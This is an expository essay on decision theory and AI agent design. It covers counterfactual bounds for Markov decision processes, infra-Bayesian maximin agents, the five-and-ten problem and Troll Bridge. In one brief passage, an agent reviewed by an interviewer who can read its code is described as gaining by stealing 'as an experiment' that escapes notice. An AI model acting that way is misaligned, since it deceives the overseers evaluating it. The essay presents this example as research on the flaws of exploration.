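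Hedging is most useful when far more is at stake according to one theory than another. An agent who takes one box because of a 5% credence in EDT gives up $1,000 by CDT's standards to avoid losing $979,000 by EDT's. Hedging can't protect her from a fault that all her theories share. EDT, CDT and FDT all rank acts by averages, and so does the hedging rule, so if averages give too much weight to tiny chances of enormous gains, combining the theories won't correct that. Hedging also can't correct a false belief about the world. The commuter would still cycle to the closed bridge however she divided her credence among the three theories.

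## Planning for the worst case when counterfactuals are known only within bounds

The commuter could have found out about the closed bridge by going to look. Other counterfactuals stay uncertain however much evidence anyone collects. Suppose a hospital runs a large randomised trial in which half of the treated patients survive and so do half of the untreated ones. At least two causal models fit these results. In the first, half of all patients would survive with or without the treatment, and the rest would die either way. In the second, the treatment saves every patient who would have died without it and kills every patient who would have lived.

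Two models can both give the next patient a 50% chance of survival, with or without treatment, but differ about past patients. In the first model, a woman who died after treatment would also have died without it, but in the second she would have survived without it. A larger trial couldn't show which model is right, because doctors can't both treat a patient and leave her untreated. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a counterfactual claim like this refers to two worlds at once, so observed frequencies and the results of interventions aren't enough to express it. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) contains an abstract version of the example, in which two models give the same probabilities for every observation and intervention, but one gives a particular counterfactual a probability of 0 and the other gives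 it a probability of 1.

Someone choosing for the next patient can often ignore the disagreement, as with the two drugs that each cure half of all patients. A court deciding whether the treatment killed the woman can't ignore it, and neither can a doctor who thinks killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. The disagreement also matters to an agent that reviews its past decisions to find which it should have made differently.

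The possible answers to a counterfactual question can be far apart even when a treatment clearly works. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, imagines a randomised trial in which average health is about 7.8 at a dose of 4 and 9.7 at a dose of 6. Alice received the lower dose and scored 5, which is 2.8 below average. In a model where patients keep their rank when the dose changes, she would have scored about 6.9 at the higher dose, again 2.8 below average. In a second model, where the ranks reverse, Alice would have scored about 12.6. Both models reproduce the trial exactly. De Lara regards the choice between them as arbitrary and impossible to test, and wants analysts to state it separately from the causal claims they can test.

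### Bounding the answer

An analyst can consider all the models instead of choosing one. In the hospital's trial, each patient belongs to one of four types: those who survive either way, those who die either way, those the treatment saves and those it kills. Since survival is 50% with and without treatment, the treatment must save the same share of patients as it kills, but that share can be anything from 0 to 50%. A treated patient who died either would have died anyway or was killed by the treatment. The probability that she would have survived without it is therefore the share it kills divided by the 50% of treated patients who die, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

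The general rule is short. Suppose that an outcome with probability p occurred, and that a different action would have led to outcome y with probability q. Across all the compatible models, the probability that y would have occurred lies between

max(0, (p + q − 1) / p) and min(1, q / p).

Sometimes these bounds are informative. If 90% of patients survive with treatment and 50% survive without it, an untreated patient who died would have survived treatment with a probability of at least 0.8, because the 10% who die with treatment can make up at most a fifth of the 50% who die without it. For a treated patient who survived, the probability of surviving without treatment is between 0.44 and 0.56.

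*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends this reasoning to sequences of decisions. In a Markov decision process, an agent moves from state to state, and the chances for the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. The paper starts from a method by Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim, which considers every rule that assigns a next state to each combination of state and action. Each assignment of probabilities to these rules is a causal model. The method searches for the models that fit the known transition probabilities and make a given counterfactual as likely or as unlikely as possible. With ten states and four actions, there are 10⁴⁰ rules, too many to list. Lally and colleagues prove that formulas like the one above give the same bounds without the search.

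Their toy example has three states, A, B and C, and only one action. From A, the system stays put with probability 0.3, moves to B with probability 0.4 and to C with probability 0.3. From B, it moves to A with probability 0.4 and to C with probability 0.6. Suppose we see the system move from A to B. Where would it have gone if it had been in B at that moment instead?

| Next state from B | Ordinary probability | Bounds without assumptions | Bounds with both assumptions | Gumbel-max model |
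|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 to 1 | exactly 0.4 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 to 1 | exactly 0.6 | 0.65 |

The last column comes from the model that researchers most often use for such questions, which Oberst and Sontag proposed in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). Each possible next state is scored by adding random noise to the logarithm of its probability, and the system moves to the state with the highest score. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which ensures that the system moves to each state with exactly the specified probability. To answer a counterfactual question, an analyst revises the noise, as with any background factor, and then changes the probabilities.

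C becomes more likely because B won, which means the noise for A and C can't have been very high. Without very high noise, the less likely of the two wins less often, so C's chance rises above its ordinary 60%. Lally and colleagues find this unreasonable. A and C were equally likely from the first state and neither occurred, so in their view the observation should not favour one over the other.

The differences can change a decision. Suppose reaching A is worth 10 points, reaching C is worth nothing, and the planner can choose between being in B and taking a guaranteed 3.8 points. Being in B is worth 3.5 points under the Gumbel-max model and 4 with both assumptions, so the choice depends on which the planner uses. Without any assumptions, being in B might be worth nothing, so a planner who wants the best guarantee takes the 3.8 points.

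### The two assumptions

The first assumption, counterfactual stability, is that a different action would have replaced the observed outcome with another only if it raised the other outcome's probability relative to the observed one's. Oberst and Sontag intended this to generalise an older assumption for two outcomes, that a treatment which helps on average harms nobody. The Gumbel-max model satisfies counterfactual stability. In the toy example, stability alone leaves the bounds at 0 to 1.

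Lally and colleagues therefore add counterfactual monotonicity. Under this condition, an outcome that occurred can't be less likely in the counterfactual case than its ordinary probability there, and an outcome that could have occurred but didn't can't be more likely. In the toy example, A and C could have occurred but didn't, so their probabilities can't exceed 0.4 and 0.6. Since the two probabilities must add up to 1, they must be exactly 0.4 and 0.6.

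Both assumptions fail in some ordinary cases. Suppose an infection is caused by one of two strains of bacteria, each found in half of patients, and each of two antibiotics kills a different strain. Either drug would save half of the patients. A patient who dies on the first drug must have had the strain that the second drug kills, so she would have survived on the second. But stability implies that she would have died on the second drug too, because survival is no more likely on it than on the first. Monotonicity also gives the wrong answer, because it implies that her chance of dying on the second drug is at least 50%.

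The hospital's trial reveals another weakness, which is that a small change in survival rates can turn a definite answer into a wide range. With survival at exactly 50% in both groups, stability rules out the model in which treatment reverses everybody's fate, and the woman who died would certainly have died untreated. But if 51% of untreated patients survive, the formulas that include both assumptions put her chance of surviving without treatment anywhere between 2% and 51%. A real trial might easily miss a difference of one percentage point.

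Lally and colleagues say that users can drop either assumption where an expert thinks it doesn't hold, and they give formulas for doing so. This is the right approach for the antibiotics, but it requires an expert who already knows something about how the drugs work. The toy example depended entirely on monotonicity, but the assumptions mattered less in their larger tests. In the least predictable environment, the average gap between the lower and upper bounds was 0.55 with both assumptions and 0.65 with neither. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the gap was almost the same either way. These averages may understate the assumptions' effect, because they leave out transitions with an upper bound of zero, and stability works by setting upper bounds to zero.

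### Planning within the bounds

Once every counterfactual probability has bounds, Lally and colleagues choose a plan by maximin, the rule of picking the option with the best worst case. The computation works backwards from the last step. At each state, it finds the least favourable probabilities within the bounds for each action, then selects the action with the highest expected reward under those probabilities. If the true causal model is within the bounds, the plan's expected reward can't be lower than the computed figure.

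They compared these robust plans with Gumbel-max plans in two navigation games, GridWorld and Frozen Lake, and in simulations of sepsis treatment and aircraft control. For each of 100 observed paths, they calculated how well each plan would do under the least favourable causal model. The average results were:

| Environment | Robust plan | Gumbel-max plan |
|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, more predictable | 346 | 304 |
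| GridWorld, less predictable | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen Lake | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | −99 | −221 |

The robust plan was certain to do at least as well in this comparison, because it maximises what the comparison measures. The informative result is the size of the gap, which shows how much a planner risks by relying on one causal model. When Lally and colleagues instead sampled causal models at random, the results were less one-sided. In the less predictable GridWorld, the Gumbel-max plan sometimes earned more than the robust plan and sometimes much less. After one sepsis path that ended in catastrophe, the Gumbel-max plan did better on average, though neither plan reliably improved on what had happened.

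The robust plans also tended to repeat the observed actions. Repeating the same action in the same state would have produced the same result, so that is the only counterfactual without uncertainty. A maximin planner chooses a different action only when it can guarantee an improvement. This makes sense after a narrow escape, but if the goal is to discover better actions, the planner will find fewer of them.

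In another test, Lally and colleagues used paths from a poor policy to estimate how well a better one would do. Their averaged bounds contained the true value, and the Gumbel-max estimate was also close to it. This is weak evidence that either approach is right about individual cases, because models that disagree about individuals can agree on the average. In the hospital's trial, for example, the model in which treatment changes nothing and the one in which it reverses every outcome both imply that 50% of treated patients would have survived without treatment.

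### When the probabilities are estimates

All these bounds assume that the planner knows the ordinary transition probabilities exactly. A follow-up paper, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, October 2026), drops that assumption. The planner estimates each probability from recorded paths and puts a confidence interval around it. The new formulas then cover every set of probabilities within the intervals and every causal model compatible with each set. If stability and monotonicity hold and the intervals contain all the true probabilities with 90% confidence, the counterfactual bounds contain the true counterfactual values with at least 90% confidence.

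Using bounds avoids the sudden change in the hospital's trial. If the doctors know only that survival is between 49% and 51% in each group, the chance that the woman would have survived without treatment is between 0% and 51%, and this range doesn't jump when the estimates shift slightly.

More data narrows the bounds only up to a point. In the more predictable GridWorld, the true value of a good policy was 333. With 10,000 recorded paths, the average bounds on its counterfactual value were 183 and 398. A million paths narrowed them to 241 and 389. With the exact transition probabilities, the bounds were 249 and 387, and more paths could not narrow them because the remaining uncertainty was about the causal model.

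The follow-up also examines how few of an agent's past actions would have had to change to guarantee a better result. In one GridWorld path, the agent walked into a fire. Changing one action would have kept the agent out of the fire in most cases, but the agent would never have reached the goal. With two changes, it would have reached the goal in over 60% of cases even under an unfavourable causal model. Plans based on the Gumbel-max model often underestimated the number of changes needed. The robust method can overestimate it, because its bounds treat each probability separately and may allow combinations that no single causal model could produce.

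### Infra-Bayesian choice

The planners above know which states exist and which transitions are possible. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor set out in 2020, aims to cover agents that can't describe their environment so completely. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can do this too, but it can also keep a set of hypotheses without giving them probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. It then values each policy by its lower expectation, the lowest expected reward the policy has under any hypothesis in the set, and chooses the policy for which this is highest.

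With a single hypothesis, this is ordinary expected value. The two kinds of uncertainty can also be combined. For example, the commuter might be sure that the chance of a flood is between 10% and 40% but have no view about where in that range it lies. Her expected ride takes between 27 and 33 minutes. Even the worst expected time, 33 minutes, is shorter than 40 minutes on the bus, so she cycles.

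Learning is harder to combine with worst cases, as the following example shows. A fair coin will send a stallholder either to the harbour or to the town square. She has no idea whether this year's customers will be locals or tourists. At the harbour she would earn $100 from locals and nothing from tourists. In the square she can sell bread, which earns $20 from locals and $80 from tourists, or soup, which earns $40 from either. Before the coin lands, her expected earnings are:

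| Plan for the square | If customers are locals | If customers are tourists | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | $60 | $40 | $40 |
| Soup | $70 | $20 | $20 |

She plans to sell bread, and the coin then sends her to the square. If she ignores the harbour, the worst case is $20 for bread and $40 for soup, so she abandons her plan and switches to soup. She does this even though she has learned nothing about her customers.

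The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping the value of branches that the agent has ruled out. Each hypothesis consists of a set of weighted probabilities for what may still happen and a fixed sum called an offset. When the coin sends her to the square, the harbour's contribution to her expected earnings goes into the offset, which is $50 if her customers are locals and nothing if they are tourists. The totals are the same as in the table, so she still sells bread. The full procedure then rescales the values without changing their order.

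Consistency makes an agent's choices vulnerable to false beliefs about counterfactuals. The stallholder's choice in the square now depends on what she would have earned at the harbour. If she is wrong about that, and would have earned $50 there whoever came, she should have planned to sell soup. An agent that forgets ruled-out branches sometimes breaks its plans, but false beliefs about those branches can't affect its later choices.

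### The 2026 experiments

In the May 2026 workshop paper *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues describe what they call the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. It handles only small problems in which the agent's situation doesn't change from one round to the next. They first checked that it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent when given a single hypothesis with the same prior (initial probabilities).

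The main experiment uses two levers. One gives a point 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the 70% lever also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which lever is the 70% one, but none to whether the world is risky. The table shows expected regret relative to someone who knows everything about the world. The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the lever with the highest expected reward.

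| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

These figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped lever, in which case each such pull would add 9.6 points of regret on average. The Bayesian with the wrong prior keeps pulling that lever because it usually looks safe, and usually discovers the trap only by setting it off. In a safe world, each pull of the worse lever adds 0.4 points of regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent's 39.6 corresponds to pulling it 99 times out of 100. The agent learns which lever gives the higher reward and then avoids it, because that lever would be the dangerous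 one if the world were risky.

The infra-Bayesian agent has a large advantage only if the Bayesian's prior is wrong and also gives risky worlds a probability below 4%. Once a Bayesian knows which lever gives more points, pulling it yields 0.7 − 10r points on average, where r is the probability that the world is risky. The other lever yields 0.3, so the Bayesian should switch to it when r is above 4%. A Bayesian that started with r at 5% would have been wrong by 94 percentage points, but cautious enough to avoid most of the loss.

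Every agent in the experiment has the true kind of world among its hypotheses, so the experiment doesn't test misspecification. The Bayesian agent fails because it gives the truth too little weight. Aryal and colleagues are motivated by environments too complex for any agent to describe, but they haven't yet shown how their agent does when its hypotheses leave out the truth.

Aryal and colleagues also gave the agent a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent took only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was below, which maximises its average winnings. But they had told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and had built into its model that the prediction depends on its policy, so the result is no evidence of how it would fare with wrong counterfactuals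 or whether it could learn from experience with a predictor. They acknowledge that an agent following evidential decision theory would make the same choices, but argue that it would do so for the wrong reason.

### Is maximin too cautious?

Critics of maximin usually say that it gives up too much to avoid unlikely losses. Suppose the commuter ignores how likely the path is to be dry or flooded. The worst ride takes 45 minutes and the bus takes 40, so she takes the bus every day. She loses 15 minutes on four mornings out of five to save 5 minutes on the fifth. Similarly, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret in safe worlds is about a hundred times that of the well-calibrated Bayesian.

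Defenders of maximin can reply that this caution comes from throwing away information, and that maximin is extreme only when the set of hypotheses is extreme. The commuter knows roughly how often the path floods, and if she plans for a range of 10% to 40%, she cycles. Likewise, an infra-Bayesian agent sure that the chance of a risky world was below 3% would pull the higher-scoring lever, which would be worth at least 0.4 points.

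That reply makes the decision depend on which possibilities are in the set. Suppose the commuter goes back to considering bare possibilities and adds a bus breakdown, which would make the trip take 60 minutes. The worst bike ride still takes 45 minutes, so she switches to cycling. If she then adds the closed bridge, the worst bike ride takes 75 minutes and she goes back to the bus. Her decision has changed twice, although she has learned nothing about how likely any of these events is. If she adds an accident that could happen on either trip and is worse than all the rest, the worst cases are equal and she can't use maximin to choose between them.

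In practice she would leave out some possibilities as too unlikely, which is the kind of probability judgement maximin was supposed to let her avoid. But this judgement is less demanding, since she can reasonably decide that the chance of a flood is below 40% without being able to say whether it is 15% or 25%. When even that is impossible, Aryal and colleagues still favour planning for the worst case. In another of their experiments, an unknown mechanism resets each lever's chance of paying every round, between 30% and 70% for the first lever and between 40% and 80% for the second. Their agent always pulls the second, and would continue even if the first had paid more often for a long time. They call this correct because whatever controls the levers might be trying to trick the agent into switching. If nothing is controlling them, the agent ignores good evidence indefinitely.

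Some of the caution also comes from measuring the worst case by reward instead of regret. The commuter's largest possible regret is 5 minutes if she cycles, on a flooded morning, and 15 minutes if she takes the bus, on a dry one. She therefore cycles if she minimises her largest possible regret, but takes the bus if she follows maximin. With the two levers, both rules favour caution, because avoiding the higher-scoring lever risks a regret of 0.4 points per pull, while choosing it risks 9.6. The case for maximin is strongest in problems like this, where people lose little by being too careful but could lose a great deal by being too bold.

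The guarantee holds only if the truth is in the set. Like the 2e bound, it relies on a limit on the agent's error that has to come from somewhere else. For Lally and colleagues, that limit includes stability and monotonicity, so a doctor who used their bounds for the two antibiotics could get a false guarantee if either assumption failed. Similarly, a commuter who plans for every flood but not for a closed bridge has a guarantee of at most 45 minutes, but will take an hour and a quarter when the bridge is closed.

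## Agents that can predict their own choice

The commuter can ask how long the bus would take because, until she decides, she might still catch it. But a computer program that can read its own code may be able to prove in advance which option it will choose, if the code settles the choice. It then has to work out what would happen if it did something it has proved it won't do.

Two standard methods fail when an agent is certain that it won't take an act. Evidential decision theory (EDT) divides by the probability of the act, so the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined. An agent that relies on formal proofs can prove anything about what follows from an act it can prove it won't take, because in formal logic "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. On a morning when the commuter cycles, "if she takes the bus, the trip takes 40 minutes" is therefore true, but so is "if she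 takes the bus, the trip takes three seconds".

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how this can lead an agent to make an obviously bad choice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and study agents that are part of the environment they reason about. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The universe is a program U that returns 5 if the agent takes the $5 and 10 if it takes the $10. The agent is a program A with three steps:

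1. Spend some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A takes 5, U returns x, and if A takes 10, U returns y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

Each program can refer to the other's code, and A can refer to its own. Since the $10 really is worth more, we would expect the search to find no proof with x greater than y, and the agent to take the $10. But if the search is long enough, it always takes the $5. The sentence responsible is

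P: if A takes 5, U returns 5, and if A takes 10, U returns 0.

The second half of P looks false, but P would be true if the agent found a proof of it. The agent would then take the $5, because x is 5 and y is 0. U would return 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half would also be true because the agent doesn't take the $10, in the same way as the claim about the three-second bus trip.

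This doesn't yet show that P has a proof. Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955, supplies the missing step. In plain words, if a formal system can prove that a proof of some sentence would make the sentence true, then it can prove the sentence itself. In symbols, with □P for "P is provable", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P.

According to the theorem, a system can prove "if P is provable, then P" only for sentences P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because we might expect it to be able to prove this for every sentence. The standard argument uses a self-referential sentence L, which amounts to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, and so can prove P. We are assuming that P is true if it is provable, so P is true. This shows that if L is provable, then P is true. That statement is L itself, so L is provable, and therefore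 P is too.

The agent's proof system can prove from the code that a proof of P would make P true, so by Löb's theorem P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5. That proof could be too long to find in the agent's limited time, but a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length gives the same result when the search is long enough.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the agent's program to the rule "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". The reduction works because once the agent has proved that it will take the $5, it can also prove that taking the $10 yields nothing. By Löb's theorem, an agent with a rule of this form will take the action in the rule. The post's example is someone who will kill himself if he can prove that he will, and will otherwise drink coffee.

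The mistake is in the agent's design, which uses the "if" of formal logic to decide what would happen under each option. The reasoning itself is valid, P is true, and the agent receives the $5 it expected. Thinking for longer doesn't correct the mistake, because a longer search is what finds the proof, and neither does experience, because the agent never takes the $10.

Demski and Garrabrant use the problem to show how little we understand about the consequences of actions not taken, even when everything about the world is known. They aren't worried that intelligent machines will run into trouble by working out their own actions. People have no difficulty taking the $10. Asked what would happen if she took the $5, a person might give an answer as absurd as the agent's, such as that she would have to be blind. Her belief does no harm because it is about the worse option, while the agent's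 absurd belief is about the better one.

### Proposed repairs

One repair, the "chicken rule", makes the agent act against any proof of its own choice. As *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* describes it, the agent takes the $10 as soon as it proves that it will take the $5. If its logic is sound, no such proof exists, because the agent would then take the $10 and make the conclusion false. The argument for P also fails, because a proof of P no longer guarantees that the agent takes the $5. The chicken rule might make it take the $10 first. To rule that out, the agent would have to prove that its own logic is consistent, which Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do.

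Another repair is to try short proofs first. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that looks for any proof about what each act leads to, then takes the act with the better result. It will take the $10, because the true payoffs have very short proofs. But a spurious proof can also be short, and it doesn't get much longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. If we replace U with a program that does the same thing in a very roundabout way, a genuine proof has to work through all the extra steps, which the spurious proof can skip. Limiting the length of the search has a similar weakness, because a limit short enough to exclude spurious proofs may also exclude genuine ones.

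Some researchers have hoped to use proof length to define what would follow from an impossible condition. Suppose the trillionth digit of pi is even, and we ask what would be true if it were odd. Deriving a contradiction from that condition takes an enormous calculation, so perhaps we can accept whatever has a short proof from it. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against this with a universe in which one act pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while the alternative pays 5. In this example, proof length selects a consequence that intuitively wouldn't follow from the act.

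*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that searches by outcome, from best to worst. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent first looks for an act that provably leads to 10. It can easily prove this about taking the $10. If it considered the $5 first and found a spurious proof that taking it also leads to 10, it would take the $5 and receive 5, so it would have proved something false. Sound logic allows no such proof, so the agent takes the $10. The method works because any act the agent has proved it won't take looks as good as possible, which gives the agent a reason to take it. This has much the same effect as the chicken rule.

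An agent could also avoid certainty about its choice by allowing for hardware faults. Every act then has nonzero probability, so EDT's formula always gives a value, but that value may be unreasonable. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that is almost certain to take a poor option and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Given that it takes the best option, it should expect to need repairs, so EDT may recommend the poor one.

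Yudkowsky and Soares give a version with numbers. An agent chooses between $1 and $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of reversing her choice, and if she learns that this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. Under EDT, the approximate values depend on what she expects to do:

| | Value of taking $1 | Value of taking $100 |
|---|---|---|
| She is almost certain that she will take $1 | $1 | −$900 |
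| She is almost certain that she will take $100 | −$999 | $100 |

So she prefers whichever bill she expects to take, unlike the man in Death in Damascus, who always prefers the city he doesn't expect to be in. If she expects to take the $1, she takes it, and her belief that only a cosmic ray would make her take the $100 is correct.

She would take the $100 if she were a little less sure of her own choice. If she thought an ordinary change of mind was ten times as likely as a cosmic ray, taking the $100 would mean about a 9% chance of needing the check-up, so its expected value would be about $9, which is still better than $1. But an agent that has read its own code may have no reason to expect a change of mind. Causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) recommend the $100 in any case, because choosing it doesn't affect cosmic rays, causally or otherwise.

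With random exploration, the agent sometimes ignores its calculations and picks an act by chance, which also lets it learn about acts it would otherwise never take. Demski and Garrabrant explain that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat those occasions differently and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. An agent that faced the five-and-ten problem many times would eventually take the $10 by chance and learn that this act was worth $10.

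However, exploration only shows an agent what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. The interviewer may not foresee a single random theft, or may not think it worth punishing, so the agent can gain by stealing as an experiment. But the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent that stole as a policy.

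Newcomb's problem can mislead an exploring agent in the same way. Suppose the predictor foresees the agent's usual choice but not its random ones. An agent that normally takes one box wins $1,000,000, and wins $1,001,000 on the rare occasions when it takes both. It concludes that taking both is better and changes its policy. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent wins $1,000 when it takes both boxes and nothing when it randomly takes one. Every experiment favours taking both, although the new policy earns $999,000 less than the old one.

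### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat's Troll Bridge problem shows that several of these repairs can cause a new error. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or go through a stream, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason, an outcome worth −10. In the simplest version, a bad reason means that the agent's logic is inconsistent.

The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and takes the act for which it can prove the highest payoff. Mathematicians generally believe that these axioms are consistent, in which case the agent could cross safely. The agent can't prove that they are, so we might expect it to stay off the bridge for lack of a proof. Instead, it proves that the bridge would blow up:

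1. Suppose that the agent has a proof that crossing leads to −10, and that it crosses.
2. By its own rule, it crosses only if it has also proved that crossing leads to a better payoff, either 10 or 0.
3. It therefore has proofs of two different payoffs for an act that it provably takes, so its logic is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff really is −10.
5. A proof that crossing leads to −10 would thus make this true, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

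The agent goes through the stream. It reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

One defence of this reasoning is that crossing would be a bad sign. The agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was safe, which would require proving its own consistency, and only an inconsistent system can do that. But a chess player who reasoned this way might reject a good move because only a confused player would make it, when the move seems confused only because she has rejected it. She has to work out where the move leads before she can judge whether making it would be foolish.

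The argument is more damaging when the agent is supposed to weigh risks. If it thought its logic had a 1% chance of being inconsistent, crossing should be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Suppose it follows EDT with a chicken rule, so that it takes any act it gives zero probability and otherwise chooses the act with the highest expected payoff. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

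If this agent crosses after proving that crossing leads to −10, only the chicken rule can have made it cross, because it expected to do better by staying off the bridge. The troll then blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can again prove that crossing leads to −10. It becomes certain of this no matter how likely it thought its logic was to be consistent. It would refuse to cross even if it would lose only a millionth of a unit in the explosion.

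Random exploration doesn't solve the problem if the troll also punishes random crossings. An agent that learns from experience and reasons about proofs may cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop. A simple trial-and-error learner that ignores proofs can do better if it starts out expecting crossing to be good, because it crosses for that reason and keeps being rewarded.

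In Troll Bridge, as in the smoking lesion problem, an agent avoids a beneficial act because the act would be a sign of something wrong with the agent. But the agent at the bridge can't just drop the chicken rule, because that rule protects it from the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem.

An agent could avoid both errors by keeping its estimate of what an act would do separate from what it can prove about the act. If it still valued crossing at 10 after proving that crossing leads to −10, it would cross for an ordinary reason, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. Proving that crossing leads to −10 would no longer make it true, so Löb's theorem wouldn't apply. But it is hard to decide what should constrain these estimates. If they differ from the agent's conditional probabilities, someone can offer it a set of bets that it will accept but is certain to lose money on. If they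 must always match, the argument about the troll works again. One proposal requires them to match in situations that really occur but lets them differ within a supposition. This would block the argument, but the proposal is incomplete without a rule for forming the estimates.

### Graphs and proofs

An agent can also avoid impossible suppositions by reasoning about a different agent. *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* suggests constructing a counterfactual agent for each option and working out what would happen to it. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent built to take the $10 receives $10, which doesn't contradict the original agent's code. But the method is close to how CDT sets the act from outside, so in Newcomb's problem it leaves the forecast unchanged and favours taking both boxes. To change the forecast too, we need to know which other parts of the world depend on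 the agent's procedure.

Soares and Fallenstein compare two ways of evaluating counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals with a logically impossible condition. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent that assigns probability p to its twin cooperating values cooperation at 2p and defection at 2p + 1, so it defects. But the programs are identical, so one can't defect while the other cooperates.

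Their graphical method adds the output of the shared program to the causal model, with arrows to both players' acts. Setting this output to "cooperate" gives a payoff of 2 and setting it to "defect" gives 1, so the agent cooperates. The calculation is easy once someone has drawn the graph, but Soares and Fallenstein point out that nobody has given a general procedure for drawing it. To draw the graph itself, the agent would have to recognise its own program even if the other player's version was in a different programming language or deliberately disguised.

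Partial copies are harder still. Suppose the other player does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperation is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defection 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The agent should cooperate only if the probability of a match is above 75%, so even a modest error in the graph, such as putting the probability at 70%, can change its choice. The graph must also cover programs that correlate with the agent's without referring to it, and it isn't clear how a change in one program's output should affect the others.

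The proof-based method avoids the graph by treating the whole environment as a program that contains the agent. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that one of its acts leads to each. In the prisoner's dilemma, it finds no proof that either act leads to a payoff of 3. It then proves that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates. The agent doesn't have to look for copies of itself, because a proof about the environment already takes them into account, even if they are hard to recognize.

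This method also requires an imaginary device that can determine whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not to build a practical program. The method needs a proof that an act leads to a particular outcome, so it doesn't suit environments that involve chance. An agent can even do worse because it predicts others well. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which two players each write down a number from 0 to 10 and are paid that many dollars if the numbers add up to 10 or less. A person who has heard that the program is an excellent predictor writes 9, and the program predicts this and writes 1.

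The proof-based method can also fail when one agent uses it to evaluate another. Suppose that High, Med and Low lead to payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and that a very simple program always outputs Low. If we use the method to find the best choice for this program, it can prove that the program doesn't choose Med. It can therefore prove that if the program chooses Med, the payoff is 3, and if it considers Med before High, it recommends Med. This can't happen when an agent with consistent logic applies the method to its own program, because the agent would then take the act it had proved it wouldn't take. The method therefore gives an agent the best payoff it can prove about its own choices, but it doesn't reliably show what would have happened if something else had behaved differently.

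### Is the gap only technical?

FDT depends on counterpossibles, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to work out everything that would follow from one. They assume the agent already has a graph of the logical dependencies, just as CDT assumes a causal graph. They say learning this structure from observation and experiment may be the largest open problem for FDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the difficulty is technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An FDT agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would differ if the agent's procedure had a different output. They note that people already handle such questions fairly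 well.

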